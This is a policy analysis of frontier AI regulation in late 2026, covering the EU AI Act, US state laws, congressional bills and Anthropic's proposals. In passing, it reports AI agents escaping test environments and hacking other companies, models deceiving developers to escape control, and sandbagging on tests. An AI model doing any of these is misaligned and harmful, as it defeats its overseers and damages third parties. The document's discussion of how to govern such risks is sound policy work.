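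The threat of a law may be too weak to stop signatories from cheating. A scandal would make Congress more likely to act, but as in the original race, the company that cheats would bear only part of the resulting loss. Suppose a law would cost each of the six companies 2, and one company's cheating makes the law 30 percentage points more likely. The cheating company expects to lose 0.6, which is less than the 1 it gains, while the six companies together expect to lose 3.6. The threat is even weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are asking for binding rules themselves.

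## Laws and bills for frontier AI

Companies are free to break the promises they made in the White House accord, but some governments have passed binding laws. The European Union can fine developers that neglect their safety duties, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI. The US Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, although its members had just published their strongest bills so far.

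To end a race, a law has to bind every serious competitor and demand more than they already do, and somebody has to be able to check that they comply. Two further requirements matter more for AI than for most products. The law has to apply before release, because companies use new models internally before they sell them and some of the danger arises then. Officials also need to be able to revise the rules within months, because models change so fast.

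### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. Every developer must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

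The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives some detail. Signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, send the Commission a report on each new model, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code mostly formalizes what the more careful companies had already promised, so it requires more change from the less careful ones. Each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

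Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million, or about eleven days of revenue. If the Commission catches one violation in three, the expected fine is at most $300 million, so the company could still profit from skipping tests if the time saved were worth more than about four days of revenue. An order to withdraw a model is a bigger threat. If the company earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it nearly $1.9 billion in revenue.

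The first big enforcement case may test how far the Act applies to a company's internal work. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web.

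The Commission could point out that the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. A court might have to decide whether an accidental attack on a real company counts as a real-world test.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Before its law took effect, New York rewrote it to resemble California's, so the two differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and who is in charge.

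| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that trigger the main duties | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue that triggers the main duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Main duty | Test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
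| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

California's law makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company does not follow it. The state does not judge whether the framework is adequate. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI can therefore legally keep the clause that lets it relax its requirements when a rival is careless.

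Enforcing companies' own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely, and it will often lead to disputes over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework and that the wording was ambiguous.

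The penalties are also small. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million in about 18 minutes. A prosecutor could count several violations, and losing such a case would bring bad publicity, but the fine itself can hardly affect when a company releases a model.

In California, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months. The duty to report accidents is narrower, because most of the listed incidents involve death or injury. If an agent hacks another company without hurting anyone, a report may be required only if the agent also deceived its developer. New York's law will add an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

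No developer seems to have been fined under the state laws yet, and nobody seems to have measured whether the laws make AI models safer. Their effect would be difficult to measure because the largest developers had published safety frameworks before California required them. The same few companies are also subject to all of these laws, so there are no comparable developers without a law to serve as a comparison group, as the workplaces that California did not inspect did.

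### What Washington controls now

No Act of Congress requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei argued in June that the order should make testing compulsory.

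By December the reviews seem to have become more like permits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The legal basis for stopping a company that released without approval is unclear. But such a company would presumably risk its government contracts and the president's goodwill, which may be enough to deter it.

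An informal permit can hold back a reckless company, but it is a poor way to end a race. If nobody publishes the standard, a careful company cannot be sure that its rivals had to meet the same one. The standard can also change suddenly, or depend on which company the White House favors. A written law would make it easier to compare how competitors are treated, even if it required no more than officials do now.

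### Whether federal law should replace state law

Until recently, most federal proposals would also have overridden the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have preempted the state laws for three years.

The draft differed from the state laws in ways that could help or hurt safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws put some duties on smaller ones too. A well-funded newcomer with almost no sales would have been exempt. But the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have suffered harm, so it could have covered near misses. The definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer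 to escape control, which the state laws include.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum, notes that this took only seven weeks. To avoid a patchwork of state rules, the bill set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft Reuters reported in September would also have overridden state laws.

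Supporters of federal preemption argue that a company should not have to obey fifty different state laws about one model. That worry is reasonable, but state laws differ little at present, since New York copied most of California's definitions. Opponents argue that a weak federal law could remove stronger state protections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thinks its sweeping preemption would have made it do more harm than good as written.

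Revesz's argument about competition between states gives some support to each side. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would cross state lines, so states are the wrong level of government to decide how much of that risk to accept, and a national floor makes sense. But that doesn't mean states should be barred from requiring more. A national floor corrects the mistake if California demands too little, but if it demands too much, part of the cost falls on customers elsewhere, who have no vote there. The danger of demanding too much seems smaller while state fines equal a few minutes of revenue.

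### Three bills in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the three main bills of early December would all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

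The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes civil penalties. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

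The MONITOR Act, which the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence for each release. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such bodies, but it has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is short of staff. An overworked agency causes delay if companies need a licence, but lets dangerous models through if companies can go ahead unless it objects. American drug law replaced a power to block with a licence requirement in 1962. A licence is the safer choice if mistakes are irreversible, but it delays many models needlessly if most are harmless.

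SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

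Such limits address the race directly, because they reduce what a company can gain by hurrying, but they would be difficult to write. A limit on computing power has the same weakness as a fixed threshold, and a company could get around a limit on test scores by training models to do badly only on the tests.

The bills also differ on liability. SAFE would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a law, Hugging Face would have a claim against OpenAI if OpenAI's agents attacked it, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. This puts the cost on the party that can best prevent the harm, since a developer decides how it trains and contains its agents. The word "unintended" seems to exclude cases where a customer deliberately uses a model for a crime. Trahan has a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties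 to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The September draft in the Senate instead imposed a duty of care, which obliges a company to take reasonable precautions and usually leaves a court or regulator to decide afterwards what was reasonable. This standard can rise without a new law as safety methods improve. But in a race to the bottom, every company can argue that it was as careful as its competitors.

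American courts rejected the defence of following common industry practice in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Like most other tugboats, they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The judge, Learned Hand, held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A court could treat AI companies the same way, but only after an accident and only if it understood which precautions they had skipped.

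### Anthropic's two proposals

Amodei's proposals for a federal law changed within six weeks. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft would have preempted some state laws.

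The word "imminent" could exclude risks that are unlikely but severe. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected death toll would be 100, twice the number in the draft, but the company's lawyers could argue that a 1 percent risk isn't imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill followed a framework the company had advocated since June and called its policies sensible.

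The draft also indicates who would pay Anthropic's outside testers, which Amodei's June essay had left open. Companies themselves could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors worried mainly about whether a plant would hire them again. Evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, which would be easier for them if the company could not replace them.

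On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers that they license, test every frontier model.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
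4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", a far lower threshold than imminent disaster. Amodei also wants a well-defined procedure to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. The principles are only an outline, and a company can endorse a broad principle more easily than a bill, so the October draft may be better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists will accept. But the later list includes duties that would burden Anthropic, which is consistent with the company wanting relief from the race.

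As a speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. If a company finished a new model every two months and had to wait 90 days, its researchers would always work with a model one or two versions behind the newest. The rule would slow every company similarly, so none would fall behind by obeying. Its weakness is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant, much as Boeing had a reason to call MCAS an addition to an existing system.

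### Could these measures end a race?

The table compares the main measures. It omits the Senate draft, whose duty of care would set a minimum safety standard only as courts or regulators defined what it requires.

| | Whom it binds | Is the floor above current practice? | Who checks | Does it cover internal use? | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a model in the EU | Mainly for laggards | The Commission | Disputed | The Commission, for thresholds and the code |
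| California and New York laws | Mainly firms with revenue above $500 million | No, each firm writes its own | State officials, mostly from firms' reports | Through reports | Mostly legislatures |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | It could be | Officials inside the firms | Yes | The regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Depends on the licence terms | Private verifiers | The licence covers releases | The regulator |
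| Revised FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | It sets no binding standard | Private verifiers | Through audits at most | Mainly the verifiers |
| Amodei's principles | All frontier companies | Yes | Evaluators inside the firms and separate testers | Yes | Not specified |

None of these laws and bills can bind a developer that stays out of the market it covers. The AI Act comes closest, since it applies in principle to a Chinese company that offers its model to Europeans for free. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and a recall is useless once people have downloaded the parameters. Within the United States, Schiff (2026) argued in September that only a law could impose monitors on "all companies", in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. All three bills bind the companies that build frontier models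 instead of leaving the duties to their customers, so they should avoid the kind of backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found when only the specialist had to meet a minimum safety standard.

The existing laws set a floor close to what the leading companies already do. They are still useful because they stop a company from quietly abandoning its promises. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, which suggests that such a floor is easy to agree on. In the two-firm table, though, a rule that required only what a hasty firm already did would leave both firms at 2. To change that outcome, a law has to require a test or delay that companies now skip when they are in a hurry. Of the three bills, SAFE is the most likely to do that.

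Checking compliance depends heavily on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for mandatory testing before release, says that such a rule is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors.

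Supporters of private verifiers answer that these verifiers can adapt more quickly. In a statement on the original FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". He also wanted the verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. This accountability is essential, because verifiers who compete for customers and bear none of the harm will compete by being lenient. A regulator could assign verifiers to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment, but that would leave much less of a market.

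The American bills differ most on internal use. MONITOR requires a licence for release, so a company that kept its best model internal would apparently not need one. It could then use that model to speed up its own research, the danger that worries Amodei most. A strict rule on release alone might encourage companies to keep models internal for longer, where the verifiers would not see them. SAFE and Amodei's principles would close this gap by requiring tests or risk assessments before internal use.

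A regulator can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can, which favours SAFE and MONITOR. But that freedom can also weaken a rule, because companies will lobby the regulator after the public has stopped paying attention. A law could limit this by letting the regulator raise the minimum standard quickly but requiring a vote in Congress to lower it.

### Is eighteen months too long to wait?

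Hashim and colleagues call delay the biggest problem with SAFE. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it in July 2027, that would be January 2029. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart in the autumn of 2026, and at that rate it would release nine more models during those 18 months.

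A long delay also gives companies time to act before a rule takes effect, as the landowners did when they cut down their pines. A developer that expected a limit on capability growth could train its largest model early, and the higher starting point might make the limit easier to meet later.

The argument for waiting is that CAISI needs time to hire evaluators, write standards and learn how to apply them. If it began too soon, it might approve models without understanding them, as the FAA did with MCAS. The emergency power is supposed to cover the waiting period, but it can help only if officials know that a model is dangerous, and most of the testing that would show this comes later.

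Congress could answer most of the complaint by setting a short deadline for incident reporting and evaluator access, and a longer one for the standards for blocking a model. A company can report incidents and admit a few evaluators within weeks, while the standards take longer to write. The early reports would also help CAISI write better standards.

### Cost, delay and the case for resilience

People who fear over-regulation worry that an agency will hold up useful products. Suppose that five laboratories each release a model every two months, for a total of 30 models a year. If a team of evaluators needs four weeks for each model, it can review 13 a year. With two teams reviewing 26, the queue grows by four models every year, and each company waits longer than the last. A third team raises the capacity to 39, which is enough to clear the queue.

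The cost of enough evaluators is small by comparison. If each of the five laboratories needed 40 evaluators at $500,000 a year each, the total would be $100 million, which the companies could pay in fees as drug companies do. Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act also stressed that it would apply to only a handful of companies. Delay is a more serious problem, and even a fully staffed agency could be too cautious. A fixed deadline for each review would limit that danger but could lead to hurried approvals, as it may have done at the FDA.

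Amodei responds to the fear that regulation would help China by proposing to combine safety rules at home with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and the copying of American models. This would protect some of the American lead while companies did their safety work, but would still give China little reason to accept similar safety rules.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do, although they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They urge governments to reform their institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means, for example, that hospitals and power companies can withstand a cyberattack, whoever launches it.

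If they are right, a law that delays a dangerous ability by a few months achieves little unless somebody uses the time to prepare. Their approach also works against foreign open-weight models, which American law can hardly restrict. It is less convincing as a defence against losing control of a very capable system, because better-protected hospitals do not stop a laboratory from building one. The two approaches need not compete for the same money or staff, and each makes the other more useful. The call for institutional reform also supports part of the case for the bills, since none of them will work if CAISI can't hire people who understand the models.

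### The president's veto

Any bill that passes in 2027 will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted, and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

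SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have no formal Republican backing, so supporters may have to offer something in return for votes. Preemption of state laws is the obvious concession, because many Republicans and most of the industry want it. Congress might then replace the state laws with a weak federal one. That could leave American developers with less binding regulation than they have now, while many voters believe Congress has dealt with the problem.
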